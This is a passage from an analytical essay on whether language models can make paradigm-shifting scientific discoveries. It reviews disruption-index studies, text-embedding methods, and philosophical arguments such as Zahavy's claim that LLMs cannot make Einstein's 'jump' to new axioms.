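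Relativity also began with an unusual choice of question. Einstein asked why the current produced by moving a magnet and a conductor relative to each other needed two explanations, and why inertial and gravitational mass were equal. His colleagues knew both facts and had accepted them. Planck asked an ordinary question about why the measured curve for heat radiation didn't fit the theory, and most specialists on radiation would have recognised its importance.

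Perhaps the most surprising feature these cases share is the reinterpretation of an existing formula. Local time and the energy portion $h\nu$ were both introduced to make a calculation work, and in each case someone else later reinterpreted the idea as a description of nature. Something similar happened with Riemann's geometry. A system that only rearranges what others have written might therefore have every symbol needed for a disruptive insight and still miss it, as Lorentz did.

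Hindsight is one good reason not to turn these features into a recipe. Historians know which doubts turned out to matter and look for their origins, and the evidence about Einstein leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Giacomini (2026), in *Conrad Habicht's 1914 Manuscript on Special Relativity*, points out that neither Besso nor Einstein's wife, the physicist Mileva Marić, left an account of how the 1905 paper came about. Historians have therefore proposed several paths to it, through philosophy, the magnet and coil, or the ether experiments.

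The examples are also all successes. Dropping a basic assumption usually fails, and people tend to forget the failures. In 1924 Niels Bohr, one of the founders of quantum theory, proposed with two colleagues that energy is conserved only on average, and experiments refuted the proposal within about a year. Keeping the existing theory often works as well. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and assumed an unknown planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Le Verrier, who had calculated where to look, also proposed an unknown planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but there was none. He could not have known from the two anomalies alone that Mercury's required a new theory of gravity.

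Finally, each of these events happened only once, so nobody can rerun 1905 without Einstein, or with a Poincaré willing to give up the ether, to see how long physics would have taken to reach special relativity. In *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, an essay on what would help machines find new paradigms, Djajadikerta also notes that history offers only a limited number of paradigm shifts to study.

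## What citation and text statistics say about disruptive work

Citation databases cover tens of millions of papers, including ones that had little influence, so they offer a far larger sample than a few famous breakthroughs. Researchers have used them to estimate how much each paper replaced the work it built on and how unusual its sources were. More recently, they have also estimated how AI use correlates with both.

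### The disruption index

When something better replaces a piece of work, later authors tend to stop citing it. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith turned this observation into a number for patents in 2017, and others soon applied it to scientific papers. For any paper, one counts three groups of later papers:

- $n_i$ cite the paper but none of its references;
- $n_j$ cite the paper and at least one of its references;
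- $n_k$ cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

The disruption index is then

$$D = \frac{n_i - n_j}{n_i + n_j + n_k}$$

and lies between −1 and 1. Suppose 10 later papers cite only the paper, 2 cite it together with its sources, and 8 cite only its sources. Then $D = (10-2)/20 = 0.4$. If the sources were more famous and 88 papers cited only them, *D* would fall to $8/100 = 0.08$, even though everyone who cited the paper itself had treated it the same way.

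*Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) illustrates the index with two physics papers that received similar numbers of citations. Per Bak and colleagues proposed self-organised criticality, a general model of complex systems, and most later papers cite their work without citing its sources. Davis and colleagues reported a Bose–Einstein condensate, an extremely cold gas whose atoms all share one quantum state. Their paper contributed to a Nobel Prize, but later papers almost always cite it alongside the earlier papers it drew on.

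The index agrees fairly well with expert opinion. *Innovation by Displacement* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) uses a survey in which 20 researchers named 190 papers that had either disrupted or consolidated their fields. The disruptive papers had an average *D* of 0.21, which is in the top 1% of all papers, and the consolidating ones averaged −0.011. When one paper is drawn at random from each group, the disruptive one has the higher *D* about 83% of the time.

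The disruption index, however, measures something narrower than a change of concepts. According to Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, the score mostly reflects whether a paper takes citations away from its single most-cited reference, much as light bulbs replaced candles. A better laboratory technique can do this without changing anyone's ideas. Li and colleagues had a language model sort 63,291 highly cited papers into theories and methods, and found that the methods scored as more disruptive. The index may therefore be a poor guide to theoretical insights like relativity. Very successful ideas can also stop being cited altogether, because people learn them from textbooks.

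### Team size and the length of reference lists

Wu and colleagues applied the index to more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014 and published the results in *Nature* in 2019. Work by small teams tended to be more disruptive. A single author was about as likely as a team of five to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. Roughly two thirds of the difference remained when they compared the same scientists' work in teams of different sizes and controlled for topic.

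Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, attribute most of this pattern to larger teams citing more references. A longer reference list gives later authors more chances to cite something on it, which moves papers from $n_i$ to $n_j$, and it also increases $n_k$. Using about 47 million papers, Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from the larger teams' papers until their lists were as short as those of single authors. Disruption then rose with team size. Larger teams were also more disruptive on a new index that Huang and Xie proposed, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results.

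Within weeks, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, showing that the new index is also biased. Suppose a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references is an obscure article with 100. At most 100 later papers can cite both, so the paper's score against that article is at least 0.8, regardless of whether it displaced its main predecessors. Reference lists contain many obscure articles, which raise the average score. The condensate paper by Davis and colleagues scores −0.55 on the original index and +0.61 on the new one. Of 511 Nobel Prize-winning papers, 107 have a negative *D*, and all but one of these score above zero on the new index.

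Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equally long reference lists and found that papers by teams were still more likely than papers by single authors to fall in the bottom 5% of *D*. This supports the claim that large teams often consolidate existing work, but it doesn't necessarily support the claim that small teams produce more of the most disruptive papers. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, had already found that the effect of team size was very small and changed sign at about eight authors. The evidence that small teams are more disruptive is therefore weaker than it seemed in 2019.

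### Has science become less disruptive?

In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Funk reported in *Nature* that the average disruption of papers and patents had fallen for decades. They counted the citations that about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents each received within five years. They also looked for the trend in the text. *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), an early version of the study, describes a falling diversity of words in both papers and patents.

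A paper with no recorded references has a *D* of 1, the maximum, as soon as anyone cites it, because $n_j$ and $n_k$ are both zero. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found that a bug in plotting software had hidden nearly a million papers with this score from the 2023 study's charts, although the averages included them. In a similar database, 97% of the papers with the maximum score had no recorded references. Holst and colleagues looked up 100 of these at random and found that 93 did cite earlier work, but the database had missed those references. Missing references are more common for older papers, so old papers looked more disruptive than they were. When Holst and colleagues left out the papers with the maximum score, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank for patents.

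Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the decline remains. They reran their analysis with the critics' statistical model, which treats papers without references separately, and *D* still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. That is close to the gap between an average paper and one that won a Nobel Prize. They also found that a fifth of the critics' sample was not research, including editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides, which are kinds of documents that don't cite references.

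*Nature* published both sides in August 2026. By then the critics' title said only that artefacts "can partially drive" the decline, but their university, VUB in Brussels, still announced that almost all of the decline disappears after correction. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, reported that more than 100 other studies had found a decline.

The index has probably fallen, but by less than the 2023 charts suggested. Whether scientific ideas have become less disruptive is less clear, because reference lists grew over the same decades. Petersen and colleagues argue that this growth alone lowers the index, and they found a slight rise in disruption between 2005 and 2015. A falling average is also weak evidence about rare events, because the average would fall if the number of breakthroughs stayed constant while the number of ordinary papers grew tenfold.

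Removing every paper without references also excludes some great papers that really have none. Park and colleagues mention Dennis Gabor's paper on holography and the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen that introduced quantum entanglement. Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity has no reference list either. If researchers keep such papers, it gets a perfect score regardless of how physicists received it, and if they remove them, it gets no score.

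### Unusual combinations

Other researchers look at what a paper draws on rather than what happens after it. Brian Uzzi and colleagues did this in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), a study of 17.9 million papers. For every pair of journals that appear together in a reference list, they compared how often the pair occurs with how often it would occur if citations were shuffled at random:

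$$z = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If chance would put two journals together 20 times, with a standard deviation of 10, and they appear together 50 times, then *z* is 3 and the pairing is conventional. If they appear together 5 times, *z* is −1.5 and the pairing is unusual. A paper cites many pairs of journals, so it has a range of *z* values. Papers with mostly very conventional pairings and a few unusual ones were about twice as likely as others to become highly cited.

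Combining references in unusual ways does not seem to go together with disruption. Li and colleagues computed both measures for 41 million papers from 1965 to 2024 and found that papers with more unusual combinations tended to have lower disruption scores. Unusual papers attracted attention quickly, while disruptive ones kept it for longer. Their example of a disruptive paper is Alan Turing's 1936 article on computable numbers, which laid the foundations of computer science. Turing worked on the same topic as his predecessors but changed what counted as an answer. The article has only seven references, all to standard works of mathematics and logic, so Uzzi's measure would classify it as conventional.

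*Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) reports the same pattern when it uses language models instead of journal names to measure how far apart a paper's sources are. It also compares two versions of the same paper, such as a conference paper and the later journal article. When the final version drew on more distant sources, it tended to be less disruptive. Comparing versions helps hold the idea constant, but later versions can also have much longer reference lists. In one pair that Li and colleagues describe, the list grew from 11 references to 47. If Huang and Xie are right about long lists, part of the drop in measured disruption is an arithmetic effect of the added references.

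Even taken at face value, the correlation is a tendency across millions of mostly ordinary papers, and it allows exceptions such as Darwin, who took an idea from economics and changed biology with it. Still, the evidence suggests that a machine built to find surprising pairings could produce many well-cited papers without increasing the number of disruptive ones.

### Looking for conceptual change in the text

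Citations show which papers people use, but not what the papers mean. *Geometric Signatures of Conceptual Reorganization* (Ntounis, Schwartzman and colleagues, 2026) tries to detect conceptual change in text. It uses embedding models, which turn each document into a list of numbers so that documents on similar subjects get similar lists. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

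For special relativity they collected 2,314 documents from 1880 to 1920 and wrote short descriptions of ten concepts, including relativity, thermodynamics and the optics of the ether. They assigned a document to a concept only if it clearly matched that description better than the others. For each year, they calculated the average position of each concept's documents, using a window of two years on either side, and measured how widely the ten positions were spread. Then they deleted all the documents on one concept and measured again. The size of the change, Δ, shows how much the map depends on that concept in that year. Finally they compared the years before and after a possible turning point:

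$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{average } \Delta \text{ after} - \text{average } \Delta \text{ before}}{\text{typical year-to-year variation}}$$

They repeated this for every concept and every possible turning point, and also for a second measure, the average distance between concepts.

Relativity's largest effect was 7.61, with a turning point in 1902. The next concept, spectroscopy, scored 1.26. Relativity had 16 papers assigned to it, and deleting 16 random papers from the same years never produced a comparable result in 5,000 attempts.

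The result rests on the 62 of 2,314 documents that passed the matching rule, only one of which matched the ether. Einstein's 1905 paper was in the collection but matched no concept well enough, so the signal comes from later works such as Minkowski's and from Emil Cohn's rival theory of 1904. Without Cohn's paper, the effect drops to 2.43. His paper probably also explains the early turning point, since the window for 1902 reaches to 1904. Ntounis and colleagues accept that their method detects when a field starts to organise itself around a concept, not when someone invents it. The method may not show even that much. Deleting a topic changes nothing before the topic has any documents, so a large effect could partly mean that papers on a new topic had begun to appear.

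The other four cases that Ntounis and colleagues tested are weaker. They are Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove; the Higgs mechanism, which explains how certain particles get their mass; deep learning; and the attention mechanism that today's language models depend on.

| Case | Turning point | Effect | Rank among ten concepts |
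|---|---|---|---|
| Special relativity | 1902 | 7.61 | 1 |
| Higgs mechanism | 1959 | 14.57 | 1 |
| Gödel's theorems | 1937 | 2.50 | 1 |
| Deep learning | 2011 | 3.13 | 1 |
| Attention mechanism | 2012 | 1.64 | 4 |

Ntounis and colleagues report that their huge number for the Higgs mechanism is an error caused by one misassigned 1956 paper about time in cosmology. Without that paper, the effect falls to 1.24 and the rank to eighth. For Gödel, deep learning and attention, the search over all concepts and years produced signals this large by chance too often to rule out luck. Relativity is the only convincing case, though one of the five embedding models tested ranked it ninth of ten.

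All five models also learned from modern text, so temporal leakage could affect the test. Gebhart and Funk (2026) explain in *SciTBERT* that such a model can make an old idea look more coherent, and closer to related ideas, than it looked to people at the time. They trained a separate model for each year from 2013 to 2025 on text available by then. These models are too recent to be useful for studying 1905, but the same approach with older text would make the relativity test much fairer.

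### AI use and the breadth of science

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), accepted by *Nature*, Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a language model to identify papers that use AI methods. Among 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025, it identified 310,957, or 0.75%. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and led their first project 1.37 years earlier.

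To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues placed papers on an embedding map and compared how much of the map samples of equal size covered. The AI papers covered 4.63% less of it. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other, so people gathered around popular results but built less on one another's work. The best explanation they found was that AI use concentrates in areas with plenty of data, and questions about the origins of natural phenomena often have little.

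Djajadikerta cites this study as an early sign of what he calls hypernormal science, in which researchers get better at prediction within existing theories and worse at asking new kinds of question. The finding fits that worry but doesn't establish it. The narrowing is small, and the study mostly covers older techniques such as image-recognition networks, with only a preliminary look at language models. Scientists who adopt AI may also differ in other ways from those who don't. Covering fewer topics also doesn't necessarily mean producing fewer new concepts, since Turing's paper would have looked narrow too.

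Measuring disruption directly gives the opposite result. Yan and Ni (2026), in *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*, studied about two million biomedical and life-science papers from 2021 to 2024 and estimated how much of each paper's text resembled the output of a language model. They compared the same author's work in the same field over time. In 2021, more AI-like text went with lower disruption. By 2022 the link had nearly vanished, and in 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT had spread, more AI-like text went with higher disruption. Before 2023, papers with more AI-like text also drew on a much wider range of fields, but by 2024 that link had shrunk by almost two thirds.

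Yan and Ni's result does not establish that language models make research more original. They counted citations for only 12 to 24 months and used a simplified index that leaves out $n_k$. The score also depends on which sources a paper cites. If a writing assistant suggests references that few other people cite, later papers will rarely cite them together with the new paper, and the new paper's score will rise without any change in its ideas. Yan and Ni also warn that their result is a correlation and does not measure creativity.

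Papers can also score higher because AI is their subject or method. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of research on the decline, includes a study of economics from 2001 to 2020 in which papers using machine learning were more disruptive than other papers, and the gap widened after 2010. Economists were adopting new tools in those years, and papers that use new methods tend to score well.

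None of these studies can identify who or what had the idea. A paper would get the same score on the index whether its central insight came from the author, a colleague or a language model. Yan and Ni's estimate concerns a paper's wording, which a model may have polished after a human did all the thinking. The index also usually uses a five-year window, so a paper from 2026 will have no comparable score until 2031.

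## Arguments about whether text prediction can reach new concepts

Citation statistics cannot show whether a machine can have a new idea, so some researchers have argued from principle about whether learning from text rules out reaching a concept that the text doesn't contain. Much of the recent debate is a response to *LLMs can't jump*, in which Tom Zahavy (2026) argued that language models are structurally incapable of inventing a theory like general relativity. Zahavy, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the theorem-proving system AlphaProof, doesn't doubt that machines can reason.

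### Zahavy's argument

Zahavy starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to Maurice Solovine. In the diagram, a curved line jumps from sense experience to a system of axioms. Logic then leads from the axioms to particular consequences, which the scientist compares with experience. Einstein held that no logical path leads from experience to the axioms.

Zahavy analyses the jump using three kinds of inference that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished and illustrated with a bag of beans. If all the beans in the bag are white and a handful comes from it, we can deduce that the handful is white. If every bean drawn so far has been white, we can infer by induction that probably all of them are. If all the beans in the bag are white and there are white beans on the table, we can guess that they came from the bag. This is abduction, the inference of a hypothesis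 that would explain a surprising fact.

Zahavy's argument then has four premises:

1. Induction could not have produced general relativity, because Newton's theory already fitted nearly every observation and left no error to learn from.
2. Deduction could not have produced it either, because axioms are where deduction starts.
3. Einstein therefore relied on abduction, and he did it by imagining physical experience, such as that of a person in an accelerating lift.
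4. Language models handle words about the physical world without any experience of it.

He concludes that language models can't make the jump. He concedes that a current model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the field equations and Mercury's orbit, and that it might have found the mistake that delayed Einstein and Grossmann by two years. He also grants that it could probably notice that a constant speed of light clashes with Newton's absolute time. The dispute is only about where the axioms come from.

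Zahavy's definition of abduction covers both guesses that use a known rule, as in Peirce's bean example, and guesses that require a new rule, as general relativity did. Language models make the first, easier kind whenever they suggest why a program has crashed, but their record on it is little evidence of whether they can make the harder kind.

### Sparse data and the compression view

The first premise is aimed at a 2008 argument by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that discovery is a form of data compression. On this view, a scientist looks for the shortest description that reproduces the observations, and the pleasure of discovery comes from finding shorter ones. If he is right, language models are already engaged in discovery, because predicting text well and compressing it are the same task. The training penalty on a token is proportional to the number of bits needed to encode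 it, so lowering the penalty shortens the compressed text.

Zahavy replies that Einstein had almost nothing to compress, and a rough calculation supports him. Suppose a catalogue lists the inertial and gravitational masses of 1,000 bodies to seven digits. Each number takes about 23 bits, so noticing that the two columns agree saves about 23,000 bits. But Newton had already noticed this, so physicists after him needed only one column. A theory that explains why the columns agree saves only the sentence stating that they do, and it adds many pages of new geometry. Explaining Mercury's orbit would have saved little more, since one extra number could have corrected Newton's prediction. A system that always chose the shortest description of the data would therefore have kept Newton's theory in 1907.

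The same reasoning works less well for quantum theory, which began with data that the accepted formula failed to fit. The lack of data is a reason to doubt that induction could reach general relativity, but that reason doesn't apply to every disruptive insight.

An error signal can also come from a contradiction between theories. Newton's gravity conflicted with special relativity, so anyone who accepted both had a contradiction to resolve. Zahavy himself says that a conflict between theories motivated Einstein and that an AI could detect such conflicts. He replies that detecting a conflict is different from finding a way to resolve it. That is true, but the argument then no longer depends on the missing data.

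The second premise is logically correct, but it does not follow that a machine cannot find axioms. A program can list candidate axioms, deduce what follows from each and discard those that lead to contradictions or false predictions. Zahavy allows something similar when he says that current systems could eliminate mistaken constraints by searching over subsets of axioms. De Lange and Raab's reconstruction of special relativity begins this way. The practical difficulty is that somebody must first put the relevant assumption on the list.

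### Whether a new premise needs a body

The third and fourth premises lead Zahavy to propose a world model, a program that simulates an environment and how it changes. He thinks a program that only generates video isn't enough, since it shows an apple falling because unsupported objects usually fall in its training videos, not because it has a model of gravity. He prefers systems like DeepMind's Genie, which generate an environment that a user or an agent can act in. An AI could then cut the cable of a simulated lift and see what happens.

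Zahavy himself separates the imagined observation from the explanation of it, and the simulator would help only with the observation. A simulator built entirely on Newton's physics already shows objects in an accelerating lift falling exactly as they do on Earth, because Newton's physics sets inertial and gravitational mass equal. Any physicist in 1900 could have worked that out on paper. Einstein's contribution was to treat the two situations as equivalent and rebuild the theory of gravity around that idea.

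Three objections concern whether a body is necessary. Yong Zheng-Xin published one in an August 2026 blog post, which *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises. The physicist Richard Feynman later found another route to general relativity. He assumed special relativity and quantum theory, treated gravity as the effect of a massless particle with certain properties, and derived Einstein's equations largely by deduction. This shows that someone can reach general relativity without imagining a lift. It is weaker evidence that anyone could have done so in 1907, because quantum field theory did not exist yet and Feynman knew which equations he was looking for.

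The second counterexample is Planck's division of energy into portions of size $h\nu$. It came out of a calculation, and nobody has suggested that he got the idea from bodily sensation.

*Abduction Without a Body?* (Farmer, 2026) makes the third and most detailed objection. Farmer accepts that bodily experience is one way to arrive at a hypothesis but denies that it is the only way. He argues that a good diagram or change of notation can expose a hidden relation, and that a system with the diagram can use the relation without ever having touched anything. His example is "identity abduction", in which someone proposes that two separately developed structures are the same object and states exactly which parts correspond. To count, the correspondence must not have been in the prompt, it must have a consequence that others can check, and the checking must come after the guess.

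He describes a case from 10 July 2026, when he showed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a figure of a model of gravitational-wave memory, the lasting displacement left by a passing gravitational wave. He asked it to search the web for similar-looking figures and examine their sources for possible improvements. Claude remarked that astronomers draw maps of weak lensing in the same style. Weak lensing is the slight distortion of distant galaxies' shapes by the mass in front of them, which astronomers use to recover that mass with a method called Kaiser–Squires. Claude proposed that the mathematics behind the two is equivalent.

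One can check the core of this by hand. Both problems break a pattern on a sphere into components numbered $\ell = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, from coarse to fine, and in both the strength of each component involves

$$(\ell-1)\,\ell\,(\ell+1)(\ell+2)$$

For $\ell = 2$ this is 24. For $\ell = 0$ and $\ell = 1$ it is zero, so neither method can recover those two components. The memory model leaves them out, and a lensing map can't determine them either.

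Farmer acknowledges that he supplied the search strategy, that the checks took place in the same project that produced the idea, and that he does not know whether the equivalence is new. He has proposed a benchmark of thirty cases but has no results from it yet. One case is enough to refute a claim that something can never happen, but a defender of Zahavy would dispute that this case is an example of the thing in question. Claude joined two theories and left both unchanged, which resembles Harvey seeing the heart as a pump. Balani and Panda suggest that Einstein's equivalence principle may also be an identity abduction, since it says that two kinds of mass are one. But Einstein's identification forced physicists to replace Newton's theory of gravity, while the lensing case does not require replacing any theory.

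### The cost of being wrong

Balani and Panda agree with Zahavy that induction and deduction are not enough and that language models lack something essential. They disagree about what is missing. In their view it is a price for being wrong. Planck, they argue, gave up continuous energy because the older physics predicted that a hot object radiates an infinite amount of energy, and he couldn't live with that. A system can replace its axioms only if holding on to a false one becomes more and more expensive. They write the condition as

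$$\frac{\partial E_{\text{cost}}}{\partial \varepsilon} > 0$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the system's error and $E_{\text{cost}}$ is the physical cost, such as energy, of the computation. A language model with fixed weights does not meet it, because a wrong answer takes no more electricity than a right one of the same length.

Zahavy asks how a mind comes up with a new premise, while Balani and Panda ask what makes it give up an old one. Zahavy would therefore expect a language model to improve if developers connected it to a realistic simulated world. Balani and Panda would expect little change unless errors in that world also had negative consequences for the system. They propose hardware that keeps adjusting its weights during use and spends more energy on larger errors, but say they have not tested this.

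Their history is shaky. Planck was responding to new measurements, not to a prediction of infinite energy, and Paul Ehrenfest did not coin the phrase "ultraviolet catastrophe" for that infinity until 1911. Planck mostly fitted a curve and then tried to justify it, so his case is a poor example of a scientist driven by an intolerable prediction.

The formal argument also has a gap. Balani and Panda prove that with fixed weights and settings, the entropy of a model's output (how evenly it spreads probability over the possible next tokens) depends only on the preceding text. They infer that entropy can't depend on whether that text is familiar or lies far outside the training data. But with fixed weights, the text itself determines how familiar it is to the model, so entropy can still depend on familiarity, just as a number calculated only from someone's height can depend on whether they are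 tall.

Ahmed Gamal Eldin tested three Llama models with 3 to 70 billion weights on tasks ranging from recalling known results to reasoning about cases far from the training text. The largest model got everything right on the familiar tasks and 17% right on the most remote ones, but its entropy per token differed by a negligible 0.011 between the two. So it was about as confident on the tasks it mostly got wrong. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, and entropy per token is a crude measure of confidence, but a system that can't detect when its old assumptions are failing has little to prompt it to look for new ones.

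The remedy may not need new hardware either. An agent that keeps revising a program until the tests pass uses more electricity the longer its answer stays wrong, which comes close to meeting the condition with ordinary chips. But such an agent needs a test, and an open scientific question may not have one.

### Trained to answer, not to question

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, gave a simpler reason in *The Einstein AI model* in March 2025. He recalls being an excellent student who became a mediocre researcher, because he could predict what examiners wanted but struggled to doubt what he had learned. He thinks developers are producing similar machines by training models to give answers that people have already approved and testing them on exams with known answers. He calls the result "a country of yes-men on servers", good at filling gaps between things that people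 already know. He argues that a breakthrough needs someone to ask whether all the textbooks are wrong.

Unlike Zahavy, who claims that a language model could never do this, Wolf says it won't until developers find a way to reward it. His claim is therefore easier to test and more likely to go out of date. His remark that models had not produced any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts is already out of date. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an eighty-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in geometry, using tools from algebraic number theory. According to Jeannot's *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), nobody had thought to apply those tools there. Wolf had expected elegant proofs, though, and didn't count them as paradigm shifts. He likewise discounts move 37, the famous unexpected move that DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, because AlphaGo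 was answering a question already defined by the rules of Go. He would be impressed by a machine that invented a game as good as Go.

Not all of his examples meet that standard. He counts gene editing with CRISPR, a bacterial immune system, as a paradigm shift, but Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier put a known mechanism to a new use, which Boden would probably call combinational creativity.

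Fortune (2025) later quoted Wolf as saying that in discovery one usually wants the most interesting result, not the most likely one. This is a fair criticism of a model that answers a plain question in its default style. But the probability of a continuation depends on the text before it. If a prompt asks for a hypothesis that contradicts the textbooks, the likely continuations are unusual hypotheses, though most of them will be bad.

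### Recombination and reinforcement learning

Emmanuel Jeannot, a French computer scientist, plainly states the most common objection. He argues that language models, however sophisticated, recombine their training text, whereas special relativity required abandoning a framework. He leaves open whether models could do this but sees little evidence to be confident that they could. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) makes a milder version of the argument. It uses the biologist Stuart Kauffman's phrase "the adjacent possible" for everything that existing knowledge already puts within reach. It describes AI as superb at exploring this, while the best human scientists create new spaces of possibility.

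One reply is that people recombine ideas too, as Einstein did with those of Lorentz, Poincaré and Riemann. If his work still counts as creating a new space, recombination can't disqualify a machine. Jeannot could answer that Einstein also rejected the assumption that all observers agree on which events are simultaneous. But a program that can write that assumption can easily write its negation.

The distinction between exploring a space and creating one is also less clear than these arguments require. Santo, Wiggins and Cardoso (2024), in *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory*, treat a scientist as a procedure that turns experience into a hypothesis, and they count a change of hypothesis as transformational. They found that one can distinguish such a change from well-prepared exploration only after choosing where the exploration began. For example, Einstein left Lorentz's framework if the starting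 point is 1904, but he may have been completing earlier work if it is Maxwell.

A stronger reply is that reinforcement learning rewards what works, so an unusual solution gets the same reward as a familiar one. AlphaGo estimated about a one-in-ten-thousand chance that a human would play move 37, but played it because its search predicted a win. By this argument, training for results can make a model produce things that were very unlikely given its training text. New axioms are among those things, so this training could lead to them.

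Zahavy discusses systems that invent variations of a problem and learn from solving them, and AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a program and an automatic scorer keeps the best. He objects that both work within fixed rules and need a score to measure their progress, while Einstein had no such score.

This overstates the difference. Einstein required that his equations reduce to Newton's for weak gravity, and he could check them against Mercury's orbit. His 1913 version failed that check, and a program that optimised for the orbit would have rejected it two years before he did. But somebody had to decide that the orbit was a fair test of a theory of gravity, and reinforcement learning requires someone to have made that decision already.

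### Small experiments and formal models

Originality is hard to judge when a model has read most of the web, so *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures it exactly on small artificial tasks. One imitates puns such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The teller must think of a word that connects *shoes* and *spies* before starting the joke, although that word comes last. In the artificial version, the model must produce two "children" followed by the "parent" they share. It sees some of the valid triples in training, and its score is the fraction of its outputs that are valid, absent from training and not repeats of one another. If 100 outputs include 70 valid ones, of which 40 come from the training set and another 10 repeat earlier outputs, the score is 20%.

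They argue that predicting one token at a time is an inefficient way to learn this. During training, the model sees both children before it has to predict the parent, so it learns to look up what the two have in common and never learns to choose a parent first. It then has to learn which children can follow each other. With 100 parents of 50 children each, there are almost 250,000 ordered pairs of siblings to learn, compared with 5,000 links between parents and children.

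Nagarajan and colleagues' experiments were consistent with this argument. They further trained a 2-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma on four tasks of this kind, once in the ordinary way and once with a method that makes the model predict all the tokens of an answer together. The second method raised the score on all four tasks, and nearly fivefold on the two that involve finding new connections. The model trained in the ordinary way mostly failed by repeating its training examples. Adding a random string before each example also made the output more varied, though the researchers don't fully understand why.

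This shows that text prediction is inefficient at these tasks, not that it can't do them, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink with more data. They say their argument doesn't cover reinforcement learning or models that reason before answering. A reasoning model can write "sneakers" in its notes and then compose the joke, which turns the task into the easy order. Three of the four tasks have no easy order, however, and they doubt that writing out every candidate is practical when there are very many. The tasks cover only Boden's combinational and exploratory kinds of creativity, not transformation, the kind at issue in relativity.

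Schapiro, Black and Varshney (2025), in *Transformational Creativity in Science*, try to describe transformation mathematically. They represent a science as a network in which each rule points to the assumptions it relies on, and an axiom is an assumption that relies on nothing else. The transformative potential of a rule or assumption is the number of others that depend on it, directly or indirectly. If rules C and D rely on rule B, and B relies on axiom A, then B has a potential of 2 and A has a potential of 3. They prove that the greatest potential always belongs to an axiom. Whatever depends on a rule also depends on that rule's assumptions, so each assumption has a potential at least one higher than any rule that relies on it.

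In their example, Newton's physics has an axiom of absolute time and a rule that momentum is mass times velocity. Replace the axiom with Einstein's two postulates and the rule becomes

$$p = \frac{mv}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

which is 25% larger than the old value at 0.6*c* and almost the same at everyday speeds.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions. It measures how far a change spreads but not whether the change is good, so replacing absolute time with a false axiom would score just as high. Schapiro and colleagues suggest having a language model build such a network from the literature and then alter its axioms to resolve known anomalies. This would search directly over rules, as Wiggins described, but it would miss any axiom nobody had written down, such as the one about simultaneity.

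In *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) come closest to testing the jump itself. They gave models a partly specified structure to complete, first without and then with constraints that rule out the simplest answer. In their smallest example, a hidden set lies between one input and one output, and the simplest answer puts a single element in it. The constraints add an operation on the hidden set that undoes itself when applied twice, keeps the element linked to the input in place, and moves at least one other element. One element isn't enough because it has to stay in place, and two aren't enough because the second has nothing to swap with. Three elements work, with the operation swapping the other two, and since the constraints allow no more than three, there is exactly one answer.

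Fourteen models gave the ruled-out answer once in 13,300 attempts across 259 problems. On one set of problems, three commercial models gave the simplest answer in 106 of 108 attempts without the constraints and the correct one in 159 of 162 with them. Language models can therefore drop an answer they would otherwise give and construct one that the data alone don't suggest. But Shi and colleagues told the models which conditions to satisfy and what form the answer should take. This is like telling Einstein that clocks in motion disagree about simultaneity and asking him for the equations. The researchers acknowledge that proposing the constraints is a separate problem, which they have not measured.

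### Stating, preferring and judging a new axiom

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one. A critic may mean that a language model cannot state a new axiom, that it could state one but will not rank it above the accepted view, or that it cannot tell a good new axiom from a bad one.

Taken literally, the claim that a language model cannot state a new concept is false. A model gives every possible token a probability above zero, so it can in principle produce any sentence. New concepts don't need new tokens either. Einstein, for example, defined simultaneity in ordinary words about clocks and light signals. But the right sentence could be too unlikely to turn up. A 20-token sentence whose tokens each have a probability of 0.3 appears about once in 29 billion attempts, though other wordings of the idea would raise the odds. Some ways of generating text also discard all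 but the likeliest tokens, which could rule the sentence out entirely. The relevant evidence is how often a model trained only on text from before the idea existed proposes it over a very large number of attempts. The result from Shi and colleagues makes a strict inability look unlikely, at least for formal structures.

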